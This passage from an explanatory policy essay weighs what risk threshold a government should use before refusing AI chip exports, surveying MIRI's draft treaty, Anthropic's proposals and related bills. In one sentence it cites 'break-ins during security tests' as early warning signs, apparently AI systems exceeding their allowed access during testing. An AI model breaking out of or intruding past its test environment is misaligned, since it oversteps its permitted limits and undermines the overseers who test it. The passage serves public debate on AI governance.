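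It also matters what happens by default when a required test is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework built around mandatory tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without it. Overworking the centre would therefore reduce safety without delaying releases. For chips, a government could reverse this default by withholding the next batch until the test results arrive.

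### For a high threshold and for a low one

A government has good reasons to keep a high threshold. A data centre costs billions of dollars and takes years to plan, and its owner needs to know whether the chips will arrive. Under the clear-risk test, both sides can argue about evidence. With a threshold of one in a million, the result would depend so much on the official's starting estimate that a new minister could reverse it without any new evidence.

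Companies could also use a low threshold against their competitors. If a speculative danger is enough to stop a shipment, every chip buyer has a reason to look for one in a rival's plans. Even a sincere warning can benefit the company that gives it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself.

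Early rules may also target the wrong danger. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because legislation written too soon could create pointless paperwork and miss the most important risks. Evidence from the transparency laws could support more precise rules once the risks were "more definite".

Refusing exports could also do harm by delaying AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, wrongly refusing exports for a few years could lead to millions of preventable deaths. Buyers might also turn to other suppliers or develop their own chips, and the exporting country would then lose its influence over them before it had better evidence of the danger.

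The argument for a low threshold starts from the fact that a government can reverse a mistaken refusal but can't easily recover chips once they are exported, and nobody can reverse an extinction. This difference weakens the objection about lost cures but not the one about rivals.

The low threshold's defenders also have a better reply to the demand for definite evidence, which is that nobody could learn from a first AI failure that killed everyone. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wants AI models to pass inspections before release, as aircraft do for the Federal Aviation Administration. But aviation inspectors learned much of what they check by investigating crashes that killed some passengers, and those lessons made later flights safer.

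Much of the disagreement is about warning time. If dangerous AI would cause several smaller disasters years before it could cause a larger one, a government can keep a high threshold and tighten its rules after the smaller ones. But a threshold that requires clear signs of danger is useless if the first sign would come only weeks before the catastrophe, because the chips will already be running. The break-ins during security tests suggest that some warnings come early. It is unknown whether there will be any warning of the most serious problems, and in September 2026 Amodei was already worried that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer.

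The concern about abuse is the best argument for the high threshold because it would hold even if officials estimated the danger correctly. But it is a better reason to require evidence than to require a high probability. A government can reject rumours about a competitor and still act on a well-supported risk of 0.1%.

### Proposals to block or limit training

The strictest current proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, was published in November 2025. Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under supervision. By outside estimates, training GPT-4,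 which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations as the ban would allow. A data centre with 760 H200s, the threshold in the November export rule, could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 39 days.

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban a whole category of activity, much as the missile regime bans exports of factories for the largest rockets. A careful company would face the same limit as a careless one. The treaty would also restrain rivals, which a unilateral refusal would not, as long as the important ones joined and inspectors could find hidden chips.

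Anthropic's proposals are nearer the middle and varied during 2026. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June, Amodei called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The Decoder describes an accompanying framework that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and meet a company-size test.

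In October a confidential draft bill from Anthropic leaked. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same thresholds as California's. The risk also had to be "imminent", according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That requirement would rule out any role for chip licensing, because a company orders chips before it trains the model, when even a very probable catastrophe is months or years away.

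*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The plan would let the government block risky training before a dangerous model exists, but it does not set a probability at which training becomes too risky.

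Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected a short delay to cost the company much.

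Amodei rejects a pause, arguing that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. He criticises people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right that the probability isn't fixed, which is a good reason to try attaching conditions to a licence before refusing it. But an official still needs to know how far the conditions lower the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make AI safe enough.

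MIRI and Amodei may disagree less about the risk threshold than about the probability of catastrophe. MIRI's leaders think building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so they would refuse the chips under all five rules, including "more likely than not". Amodei writes that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop." A government unsure who is right needs a rule for the probabilities in between, and neither proposal includes one.

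Amodei's five principles apply to developers, and the chip bills he supports mainly concern China, so neither would require a chipmaker to turn away an American developer. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China much as it reviews major arms sales. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation could move forward when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it.
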